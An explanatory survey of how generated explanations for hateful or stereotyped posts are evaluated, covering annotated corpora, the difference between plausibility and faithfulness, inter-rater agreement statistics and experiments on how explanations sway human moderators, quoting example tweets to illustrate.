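# Automatic and Human Evaluation of Generated Explanations for Harmful or Stereotyped Content

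## What the explanations are and what they are judged on

Language models that moderate online posts can classify them as hateful or harmless and can also write a free-text explanation, one or more sentences on why a post is or is not harmful. The explanation usually names the group the post attacks and what the post implies about that group. Moderators can use it to judge how serious a flagged post is, and a platform can show it to the post's author before the post goes up, in the hope that the author reconsiders. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) gives both uses as reasons for generating explanations. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) adds a legal reason, citing the European Union's Digital Services Act and the growing demand for transparency about automated decisions.

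Explanations are harder to evaluate than labels, which can be compared with the answer most annotators chose, because an explanation has no single correct answer. Researchers have asked people or other language models to rate explanations, measured how closely explanations resemble a human-written sentence, removed the cited words from the post to see whether the model's decision changes, and combined several checks into a single score. These methods measure different things, but papers often use the same word for several of them.

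### One tweet and three ways to explain it

The corpus that ElSherief and colleagues built, also called Latent Hatred, consists largely of tweets from American hate groups. One tweet in it reads "illegal immigrants are not americans dems have no right to an opinion depo" and breaks off there, presumably partway through "deport". The annotator's explanation reads "Illegal immigrants should get deported". That sentence is the tweet's reference, meaning the human-written explanation against which researchers score generated ones. Huang, Kwak and An (2022), in *Chain of Explanation*, print it next to the output of language models they had trained on the corpus:

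- GPT-2, given only the tweet: "Immigrants are not citizens of the US"
- GPT-2, also told that the tweet is hateful and whom it targets: "Immigrants are not Americans"
- BART, with the same extra help: "Immigrants are taking over society"

GPT-2 and BART are tiny by 2026 standards, but their mistakes are still instructive. GPT-2 twice restates what the tweet says openly. BART produces a familiar stereotype about immigrants that the tweet does not contain. All three outputs drop the word "illegal", which widens the target from people without legal status to immigrants in general.

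Explanations of hateful posts come in three forms. A rationale is a set of words in the post that an annotator has marked as evidence for its label. In this tweet, those words might be "illegal immigrants" and "not americans". An implied statement is a short sentence that states what a post implies but doesn't say outright, such as the reference above. A free-text explanation has no fixed format. For this tweet, it might read, "The tweet treats undocumented immigrants as outsiders who should be expelled, and dismisses Democrats who would object."

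Huang and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision, can give a reasonable explanation of explicit hate by highlighting the offending word. But they can only highlight words that are in the text, and the tweet in the running example contains no slur. "Illegal immigrants" is a common phrase in American politics, and "not americans", read literally, is close to a remark about citizenship. The tweet is hostile because it demands deportation, and that demand depends on the four letters "depo".

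*HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) gives two clearer examples of how little marked words can explain. Marking the word "ginger" does little to show that it can be a slur against redheads. A joke that dark humour is like a job, because not everyone gets it, relies on a stereotype about race and unemployment, but none of its words mention race. Even so, seven of the ten explainable hate speech datasets surveyed in the paper rely mainly on marked words.

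### What the annotators wrote

Most of the research relies on three corpora. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known collection of rationales. The third corpus is Latent Hatred.

| | SBIC | HateXplain | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 44,671 | 20,148 | 22,584, of which 6,346 have explanations |
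| Main sources | Reddit, Twitter, Gab, Stormfront | Twitter, Gab | Twitter accounts of US hate groups, 2015–2017 |
| Annotators explaining each post | Three | Two or three | Two |
| What they supplied | The targeted group and two to four stereotypes about it | Marked words | The targeted group and an implied statement |

For SBIC, crowd workers in the United States and Canada first said whether a post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it was lewd. Those who found it potentially offensive also said whether it targeted a group, and wrote down the stereotypes in short phrases such as "women are less qualified". One post can therefore have several different references. For a joke that puns on shooting drugs and shooting people, the stereotypes listed for Black people are "do drugs", "kill people" and "commit shootings". A generated explanation that matches only one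 of these may still be fine.

The corpus is also skewed in its sources and annotators. Three Reddit forums for deliberately offensive jokes supplied almost 14,000 of the posts, and ElSherief and colleagues classify 31% of SBIC as questions leading up to a mean joke. The annotators were 82% White, and Sap and colleagues say they take a US view of bias and power. The references record what those annotators thought a post implied, which is not always what the targeted group would have said.

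Mathew and colleagues found their posts by searching with lists of abusive words, and the rationales reflect this. Annotators marked about 5.5 words per post, out of an average of 23. The three words they marked most often in hate speech, two slurs and "moslems", appear in 30% of hateful posts. The top three for offensive posts appear in 47% of those posts. So HateXplain mostly covers explicit hate, and an evaluation method that works on it may not work on the tweet used as the running example. Posts that the annotators considered normal have no rationales, so there is nothing to compare with a model's explanation of why a post is harmless.

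HateXplain's labels are also unreliable. In 919 cases, the three annotators picked three different labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these disagreements and judged 335 of the cases problematic. They didn't review the other posts, so the count excludes any errors the classifier and annotators might share. It suggests that an explanation can score worse for supporting a reasonable classification.

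ElSherief and colleagues built Latent Hatred from the opposite kind of search. They collected 4.7 million tweets from hate group accounts and discarded those that looked explicitly hateful. Crowd workers sorted the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither. They agreed less than 30% of the time on finer categories, such as irony or white grievance, so three trained research assistants assigned those instead. For each implicitly hateful tweet, two annotators then named the targeted group and completed a phrase such as "GROUP are" or "GROUP commit".

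The human annotators were instructed not to copy from the post, but in the running example, "Immigrants are not Americans" does copy from it. Latent Hatred includes some posts from SBIC, added to balance its categories, so a result that holds on both corpora is slightly less independent than it looks.

Researchers sometimes treat an implied statement as a full explanation. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with Latent Hatred's references and called both "natural language explanations". ChatGPT was asked to explain its answer in one sentence, while the annotators were asked to fill in a pattern. One reference, "Non-white people are enemies", was never meant to persuade a reader that a tweet is hateful, so comparing the clarity of the two forms partly measures the difference in instructions.

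### Five qualities that come apart

Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what led the model to its decision. The distinction comes from general research on explaining language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of why the two need separate tests.

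Suppose a classifier flags the tweet in the running example only because it contains the word "illegal". Without that word, the classifier would call the tweet harmless, while removing anything else would not change the label. The free-text explanation about outsiders who should be expelled is then plausible, because it describes the tweet well, but unfaithful, because it misstates why the classifier flagged it. "I flagged this because it contains the word 'illegal'" is faithful, but few moderators would accept it as a reason.

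Causal grounding is narrower than faithfulness. It means that removing or altering the evidence an explanation cites changes the model's decision, which researchers check with deletion tests. For example, an explanation could quote "illegal" and claim that the word is an insult to Democrats. The quoted evidence passes the test because the decision depends on that word, even though the stated reason is nonsense.

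Stereotype awareness is whether an explanation correctly names the targeted group and the stereotype invoked, without endorsing the stereotype. BART's "Immigrants are taking over society" names a group and a stereotype, but both are wrong for this tweet. The human reference, "Illegal immigrants should get deported", is not ideal either. It states a demand but not the tweet's assumption about the people it would deport. Because it is a bare assertion, readers also can't tell whether the writer is reporting the tweet's message or agreeing with it. A free-text explanation can make this clear by starting with "the tweet implies that".

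Socio-cultural accuracy is whether an explanation correctly interprets the slang, events, history and social relations that the post's meaning depends on. To understand the running example tweet, the reader has to know that "dems" are Democrats, that the American parties fight over immigration, and that "depo" here is probably not short for "deposition". An explanation could identify the hostility to immigrants but fail to explain why the tweet mentions Democrats.

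*RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case among its generated explanations of Italian Facebook comments. One comment praises "the dignified silence of relatives" and complains that the show must go on. The comment appeared under a headline about Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken publicly about violence against women after her sister Giulia was murdered by an ex-boyfriend in 2023. Without background material, the model's explanation was that the comment implied women are exploited to attract audiences. When the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the murder, the explanation was that the comment implied women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified. The first explanation is fluent and about misogyny, so a rater who did not know the Cecchettin case might well have accepted it.

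Knowing the background is not enough, though. In the 2023 study, Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a tweet asking whether "identitarianism" had better prospects than the "alt right" label, and collected three answers on whether the tweet was hateful. In one, ChatGPT said the case was unclear. It correctly linked the group Identity Evropa to white supremacist views but found nothing hateful in the tweet. In another, it said yes, because the tweet promotes a white-centred future. In the last, it said no, because the tweet merely asks for an opinion. Each reason sounds plausible on its own, so plausibility is not good evidence that a verdict is correct.

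### Faithful to what?

The word "faithfulness" has two meanings in this literature. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously poor one.

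Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness in this sense, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary." Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents how the model works.

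There is still no accepted test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found, and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses the same definition, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task and model.

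In its other sense, "faithful" means supported by the post. Crescenzi and colleagues had two experts score explanations from 0 to 2. An explanation gets 2 if it identifies the implicit misogynistic assumption and the retrieved evidence clearly supports it, 1 if it is vague or incomplete, and 0 if it contradicts the text or invents content. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), a study of hateful memes, also had raters score "faithfulness to the meme's intended message", among other criteria. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, both studies measured plausibility, because people judged the explanations without examining the model's decision process.

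The ratings are still useful. A moderator who has to decide whether a post breaks the rules needs an explanation that fits the post, and may not care how the classifier worked. For someone auditing the classifier, how it worked matters more. But the scores for these two qualities can't be compared directly. Crescenzi's raters would probably give GPT-2's "Immigrants are not Americans" a 1, because the tweet says nearly that and the explanation misses the rest. That rating would not measure how any model classified the tweet. In HateXplain, one "faithfulness" figure for the classifier BERT is 0.447, the average drop in its confidence after the researchers deleted the words it had given most weight. An average rating of 1.5 on the 0-to-2 scale is neither better nor worse than that. Hu and Lee's score involves both qualities, since it requires an explanation to quote the post and then measures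 whether the quoted words affect the prediction.

### Reading the agreement figures

Any quality that people judge raises the question of whether they judge it alike. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, is a poor guide because raters can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer, then

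kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is read the same way, but it is calculated as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing ratings, and on a seven-point scale it can treat ratings of 6 and 7 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 7.

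Chance agreement is high when nearly all the answers are the same, and this can make kappa look dreadful. Say two raters check whether each of 100 explanations names the right group:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 91 | 4 |
| **Rater A: no** | 4 | 1 |

The raters agree on 92 explanations, so p is 0.92. Each says yes 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If the 92 agreements had been split evenly, 46 on yes and 46 on no, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84. The low kappa reflects a real gap in the evidence. The sample has so few bad explanations that the raters have had little opportunity to show they can recognise one, and they agreed on only one bad explanation.

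SBIC's annotators judged whether a post's author seemed to belong to the group the post targeted. Only about 5% of their answers were yes, and they agreed 94% of the time, but alpha was just 0.17. Their answers on whether a post was offensive split much more evenly, and there agreement was lower, at 76%, but alpha was higher, at 0.51.

Agreement values around 0.4 to 0.6 are normal in this field. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, and the research assistants who categorised Latent Hatred's tweets reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 early on and 0.55 halfway through. These figures all concern choices from a fixed list, so they don't measure whether two annotators would write the same implied statement. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure agreement on marked words directly, and report an alpha for HateXplain of 0.49 on the rationales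 and 0.42 on the labels. They stress that annotators can agree on a label but mark different words for it, and they regard much of this as real variation in how people read a post, which a majority vote would discard.

Agreement scores also depend on how a study obtained them. In the 2022 study, Huang and colleagues first had crowd workers rate explanations and got an alpha of 0.14. They then hired three experienced research assistants and dropped the explanations on which consensus was too hard to reach, which left 68 of 100. Alpha rose to 0.35, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from better raters and how much from easier items. Crescenzi's two experts began with a kappa of 0.505 on faithfulness for Italian and 0.454 for English. After they discussed their disagreements and rated those cases again, kappa rose to 0.925 and 0.702. The initial scores are the better estimate of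 the agreement two new experts would reach.

Spearman correlation shows whether two measures rank the same explanations in the same order. It is the correlation between the two sets of ranks, and it is the usual way to compare an automatic score, such as the text-similarity measure BERTScore, with human ratings. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. If readers rank four explanations 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

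Rank correlation compares only the order of scores, so a metric can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still score every explanation far too high. When raters barely agree, as with an alpha of 0.35, a weak correlation may be due to the ratings as much as to the metric.

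## Surveys and experiments with human readers

Human evaluation takes two main forms. In a rating study, people read a post and its explanation, then score the explanation, for example from 1 to 5 for clarity. In a reader experiment, some people see an explanation and others don't, and the researchers compare what the groups decide about the post. For the deportation tweet, raters might score how clearly "Immigrants are taking over society" explains it. In an experiment, the researchers would check whether people who read that sentence are more likely to call the tweet hateful, and how long they take to decide.

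The results of both depend on who takes part, what the researchers ask, and what else the participants can see.

### Who takes part

Most studies use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers can afford to hire hundreds of them and can screen out careless ones. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BiasX*, started with 731 workers and had 454 left after a qualification round, dropouts and further checks. But screening doesn't give workers knowledge of slang or politics, and those in the 2022 *Chain of Explanation* study agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. In *BiasX*, more liberal participants labelled both easy and hard posts more accurately than more conservative ones. The researchers had decided which labels were accurate, so the gap may partly reflect who shared their definition of toxicity.

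Other studies use specialists. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, recruited 18 volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and cyberbullying. In the misogyny study by Crescenzi and colleagues, two authors did the rating themselves, one of them a researcher on online misogyny and a feminist activist and the other a master's student. Specialists are more likely to notice that an explanation misreads a slur, but their ratings don't show whether an ordinary user would understand the explanation. Authors who rate explanations for their own study also have a stake in the result.

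Many explanations are meant for professional moderators, but few researchers can get access to them. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had access for *Explainability and Hate Speech* because several of them worked at Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it matters if readers belong to the group under attack. The 283 participants, about half of them Asian, judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Only six were hateful. A third of the participants saw the tweets alone, and a third saw them with the most influential words highlighted. The rest saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer flagged.

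Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task, each on a five-point scale. The total rose by 3.4 points among those who saw no explanation and by 1.7 among those who saw highlights. With counterfactuals, it rose by 4.1 among Asian participants and 1.7 among the others. Asian participants were also faster with counterfactuals, taking 257 seconds compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a platform looking only at labour costs would have a reason to give this work to the people it upsets most. These differences have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and come from many comparisons, so the findings are only suggestive.

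In the same study, participants who had seen counterfactuals agreed slightly more with anti-Asian statements after the task than those who had seen no explanation. One counterfactual removed the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet but kept an insult to Chinese people, which may have made the insult look acceptable. This measure of agreement is weak, however, because two of its three statements are about the Chinese Communist Party.

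### What raters score and what they can see

Researchers sometimes define the same term differently. In a study of ChatGPT, Huang and colleagues (2023) defined informativeness as how relevant an explanation is to why a tweet would be considered hateful. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) defined it as whether the explanation adds something new, such as background. The reference "Illegal immigrants should get deported" could do well on the first definition and badly on the second, because it adds little to the tweet.

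Raters may also fail to separate qualities that researchers distinguish. Wang and colleagues asked, in separate questions, whether an explanation seemed valid and logical (soundness) and whether it seemed convincing (persuasiveness). For every type of explanation they tested, the two averages were within 0.4 points of each other on a five-point scale, so asking more questions doesn't guarantee more information. Raters in *Demystifying Hateful Content* judged explanations of 150 memes on clarity, accuracy, cultural relevance, helpfulness and recognition of hateful elements, and a well-written explanation could easily score higher on all five.

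One remedy is to tie each score to a practical consequence. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), another study of hateful memes, raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 4. A 3 meant that a moderator could use the explanation after light editing, and a 2 meant that it needed major edits. Raters are more likely to agree on what "needs major edits" means than on what "somewhat clear" means.

Scales of different lengths also make results hard to compare. On scales that start at 1, clarity scores of 5.39 out of 7 and 3.93 out of 5 both lie 73% of the way from the bottom to the top. Some researchers avoid scales and ask raters which explanation is better overall. Crescenzi's raters had to weigh correctness, clarity, usefulness and invented claims in a single choice, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.29 for Italian and 0.33 for English, lower than for their faithfulness scores.

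The material shown alongside an explanation can affect ratings as much as the question raters are asked. In *ExPO-HM*, raters also saw the human-written reference. This helps raters who don't understand a meme, but it probably also leads them to favour explanations that resemble the reference. A generated explanation could then lose points for identifying a second stereotype that is equally present in the meme but missing from the reference.

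The model's own verdict also strongly influences people's judgments. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Among workers who had no help, the majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had assigned, compared with 81–87% among workers who saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions.

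The researchers then used the workers' answers to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines the shares of wrong and missing tags, was 0.47 when workers answered without help and 0.79 when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's tags, although the tags were the same. Agreement among workers also rose, with the share of GPT-4's tags chosen by all five going from 8% to 38%. Workers with highlighting were more confident but no faster.

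These explanations were not about hate speech, but the problem is hard to avoid with hate speech because anyone who reads "this tweet is hateful because" has already seen the verdict. Researchers can reduce the effect by having people judge the post before they see the explanation.

### ChatGPT against human annotators

Huang and colleagues compared one-sentence explanations from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT with human-written explanations from the Latent Hatred dataset for 100 implicitly hateful tweets. Three crowd workers rated each explanation for clarity and informativeness on scales from 1 to 7, with ChatGPT's and the human-written explanations rated in separate runs. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity, compared with 4.68 for the human-written ones (p < 0.001). Informativeness did not differ significantly (p = 0.49).

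ChatGPT's lead on clarity comes partly from its different instructions. The tie on informativeness is harder to interpret because workers rated how well an explanation showed why a tweet would be considered hateful, but ChatGPT didn't classify every tweet as hateful. In the larger set of 795 tweets from the same study, it classified 80% as hateful. Some of the rated explanations therefore presumably argued that the tweet was harmless, which would lower their scores even if they were good explanations. Experienced research assistants also reviewed the ratings and settled disputes, so the averages reflect more than the crowd workers' opinions. Neither rating measured whether an explanation named the right stereotype.

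Liartis and colleagues provide ratings of newer models. They selected 1,600 tweets in English, French and Greek, and built a system that combines a language model with vocabularies of derogatory terms. Their 18 volunteers labelled the tweets and rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 for content and fluency. These are the averages for the version that used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025:

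| | Content | Fluency | Share of flagged tweets that were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 4.66 | 92% |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 | 96% |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 | 75% |

The system raised many more false alarms in Greek, and its content ratings were about a point lower there. Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the variation in content scores to wrong classifications. An explanation of why a harmless tweet is hateful can't be correct, even if it is fluent. The content score therefore partly measures the classifier, and a fairer test of the explanations would compare ratings only on tweets the system had classified correctly. Raters complained most often about irrelevant information and wordiness, and some noted that explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was.

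### Explanations that change readers' minds

ChatGPT disagreed with the Latent Hatred dataset's labels on 159 of the 795 tweets, judging them harmless or saying it was uncertain. Huang and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge these tweets, scoring each answer +1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for unsure. The average score was −0.41 among workers who saw only the tweet, −0.52 among those who also read ChatGPT's explanation, and +0.29 among those who also read the human-written one.

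Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's explanations reinforce people's views and that the human-written ones are less convincing, because readers' score after the human-written explanations (0.29) is closer to zero than their score after ChatGPT's (−0.52). But readers started at −0.41, so the human-written explanations moved them by 0.70 and ChatGPT's by 0.11. The smaller shift may not be real, since 0.11 is too small to produce the test statistic in the paper (t = −13.75), although the gap of 0.81 between the two explanations could. The human-written explanations had the larger effect on readers in this second experiment, even though crowd workers in the first, which used different tweets, rated them as less clear.

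Wang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with GPT-3. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, half with a majority label of hateful and half with a majority label of normal. The original annotators had disagreed about half of the tweets. For every tweet, the researchers had GPT-3 write one explanation of why it was hateful and another of why it was not. One prompt asked for the reason directly, another told GPT-3 to think step by step, and a third asked only for the tweet's context.

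The study had 2,400 respondents across eight conditions, but only three people rated each tweet in each condition, which works out at one tweet per respondent. The table shows how hateful respondents found the tweets on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What readers saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Direct explanation of why it is hateful | 3.64* | 3.94 |
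| Direct explanation of why it is not | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Both direct explanations | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step explanation of why it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step-by-step explanation of why it is not | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step explanations | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82* | 4.05 |

*Significantly different from the tweet alone (p ≤ 0.05).

For non-hateful tweets, the wrong direct explanation raised the score by 0.48 and the right one lowered it by 0.43, a shift of about the same size. Wrong step-by-step explanations changed the score much less (+0.09 and −0.15), and neither change was significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted reasons to defend a false verdict at length, and that readers noticed.

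Wang and colleagues' main result is that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority label from three readers who saw an explanation differed from the majority label from three others who saw none. Some labels would have changed anyway with new readers, especially on tweets that had already divided the original annotators, and the study had no second group without explanations to measure how many. The shifts in average scores are better evidence, because the significant shifts for one-sided explanations all go in the direction of the argument.

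Showing both explanations left the averages almost unchanged. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and the pair of direct explanations changed many majority labels. The step-by-step pair changed fewer labels, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it never scrolled to the end. Excluding those readers reduced the number of changed labels further.

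### Faster or more accurate moderation

Some of GPT-3's explanations were deliberately generated to defend a false verdict, so Wang and colleagues' results show how much harm an explanation can do, rather than how much a typical one does. Zhang and colleagues tested whether explanations could improve decisions by having 454 crowd workers act as moderators for 30 posts from SBIC. Ten posts were easy. A classifier had got the other 20 wrong, ten of them toxic and ten harmless. One of the hard toxic posts tells someone to let one of the boys carry something because it's too heavy for her.

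Some workers saw only the posts. Others also saw the name of the targeted group, a full explanation written by GPT-3.5, or a full explanation written by the researchers. The researchers' explanations raised workers' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on hard toxic posts, 7.7 on hard harmless posts and 4.7 overall. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts. A possible reason appears in the table below, which shows how often the explanations gave the right verdict and how often the workers who read them did.

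| | GPT-3.5 correct | Its readers correct | Researchers correct | Their readers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard toxic posts | 60% | 56.4% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Hard harmless posts | 90% | 77.7% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Easy posts | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 97.0% |

These figures group the workers' four options, which ranged from allowing a post to blocking it, into two categories, harmless and toxic. That may be why the gap between the two groups of readers on hard toxic posts is 7.7 points here rather than the 4.8 that the reported gains imply.

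Wrong explanations made readers less accurate. GPT-3.5 described one implicitly toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of people who had no explanation. The researchers also wrote explanations themselves, knowing the right answers, but people who read those still got more than a third of the hard toxic judgments wrong. The study used only ten posts of each type, so these percentages could be quite different with another selection.

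Explanations also increased the median time per post, from 10.6 seconds to about 15 with full explanations. The median was 14.6 seconds when workers saw only the targeted group's name, even though that is just a word or two. Of the workers who saw only the name, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who read a full explanation. Readers given only the name apparently still had to work out the stereotype, which is harder than identifying the target.

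Calabrese and colleagues tested explanations on 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a description of the policy rule the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with a structured explanation. A structured explanation marks words in the post and labels their roles. In "immigrants are parasites", it would tag "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three settings and the posts shown in each varied between moderators.

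The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The policy descriptions made no measurable difference. With structured explanations, 36% of moderators became significantly faster and 12% became slower. The slower ones had all seen structured explanations in their first round, while they were still getting used to the posts. Accuracy did not change significantly in either setting.

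The researchers used human-made explanations with added errors because the best available model for producing explanations had an F1 of about 53%. Ten percent of posts were harmless but flagged, and another 10% were hateful but had a wrong explanation. Even on those posts, moderators were no less accurate than without explanations. The study therefore shows what a fairly good system could achieve. It doesn't show that free-text explanations save time, because the moderators never saw any.

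Explanations slowed Zhang's crowd workers by more than four seconds but made Calabrese's moderators faster. Differences between the studies may explain this. Zhang's workers had extra text to read, and the researchers had picked posts that were difficult. Calabrese's moderators already knew the policy, and the tags were on the post they had to read anyway.

### When the assistant is wrong

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. The Digital Services Act requires people who report illegal content to give reasons. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany saw a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. They had to find the legal provision that an illegal post violated, such as the one on hate speech or the one on incitement.

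A third of the participants worked unaided. Another third had an assistant that highlighted one provision and briefly justified it. The rest had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions without selecting one. For each participant with an assistant, the advice was right on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

| | One justified suggestion | Arguments for and against |
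|---|---|---|
| Users correct when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Users correct when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 4.7-point disadvantage when the advice was right is not statistically significant, but there may still be a real difference. If these estimates are accurate, the arguments for and against produce more correct reports overall when the assistant is wrong more than about one time in seven. The assistant's most damaging mistakes were near misses, such as suggesting the incitement provision for a case of hate speech. Users caught irrelevant suggestions much more often.

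This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that people are harder to mislead when they see both sides. However, the two assistants differed in more than wording, because only one highlighted a provision on the screen. Although users made better choices, two trained annotators who rated the justifications users wrote for their reports found no reliable difference between people with either assistant and people with none.

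One-sided explanations don't always mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that quoted the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the system's verdict. Readers who saw these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than those who saw none. The researchers think explanations focused on evidence may make flaws easier to spot, but warn that this could fail with longer documents. It could also fail with implicit hate speech, where the decisive evidence is often not in the post. For example, someone who doesn't know what "depo" is short for can't check an explanation of the deportation tweet by rereading the tweet.

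### Good ratings and good decisions

Several of these studies measured both what people thought of explanations and what they did with them, and the two don't always match. In *BiasX*, 77.1% of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations said the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78.1% of those who read the researchers' explanations. But GPT-3.5 was wrong about 40% of the hard toxic posts, and its explanations helped readers much less on those posts than the researchers' did. The survey alone would not have shown this difference.

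Wang and colleagues' ratings are an even less reliable guide to correctness. On non-hateful tweets, direct explanations that wrongly called the tweet hateful scored higher than correct ones for both persuasiveness (3.37 versus 3.03) and soundness (3.49 versus 3.14). Many of HateXplain's normal tweets contain slurs, which makes it easier to argue convincingly that they are hateful than that they are not.

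An explanation that readers rate poorly may still do harm by influencing their judgment. One tweet in the study told people to ban the Nazis before worrying about its author's tweets. Without an explanation, two of three readers rated it non-hateful. Three other readers saw GPT-3's explanation, which claimed that the tweet played down Nazi ideology. They rated the explanation 2.0 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, yet two of them rated the tweet hateful. With only three readers in each group, this is weak evidence.

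Readers' preferences can also predict one outcome but not another. In Calabrese's study, 84% of moderators preferred structured explanations, which made them faster but not more accurate.

This matters for automatic evaluation because researchers usually defend a metric or an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with humans. Suppose a metric always scored the correct explanation of a non-hateful tweet higher than the wrong one. It would agree poorly with the persuasiveness ratings that Wang and colleagues collected for direct explanations, but very well with how those explanations affected readers' judgments. Both comparisons measure agreement with humans, so a correlation is hard to interpret unless the paper reports what the humans did.

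*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues for judging explanations by how much they can improve a decision. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because those explanations contained little that people didn't already know. The paper recommends first testing how well people do without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For the deportation tweet, a moderator in another country might need to be told that "dems" are Democrats, but an American moderator would not.

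Measuring how well readers make decisions is difficult because someone has to know the right ones. Zhang and colleagues kept only hard posts that at least two of them thought had a clear answer, which excludes the posts that divide people most. Calabrese and colleagues scored professional moderators against labels from crowd workers, although platforms treat the moderators' decisions as the correct ones.

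## Scoring explanations by similarity to a human reference

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers who train models to explain hateful posts usually score the output automatically. A program measures how similar each generated explanation is to the human-written reference. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) note in *Is Explanation All You Need?* that most studies of explanations written by large language models rely on such scores.

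Four scores are common. BLEU and ROUGE-L count the words that the generated explanation shares with the human reference. BERTScore compares numerical vectors that represent the words, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict how a person would rate the match.

### Counting shared words

The simplest comparison uses precision and recall. Precision is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the explanation. F1 combines them:

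F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

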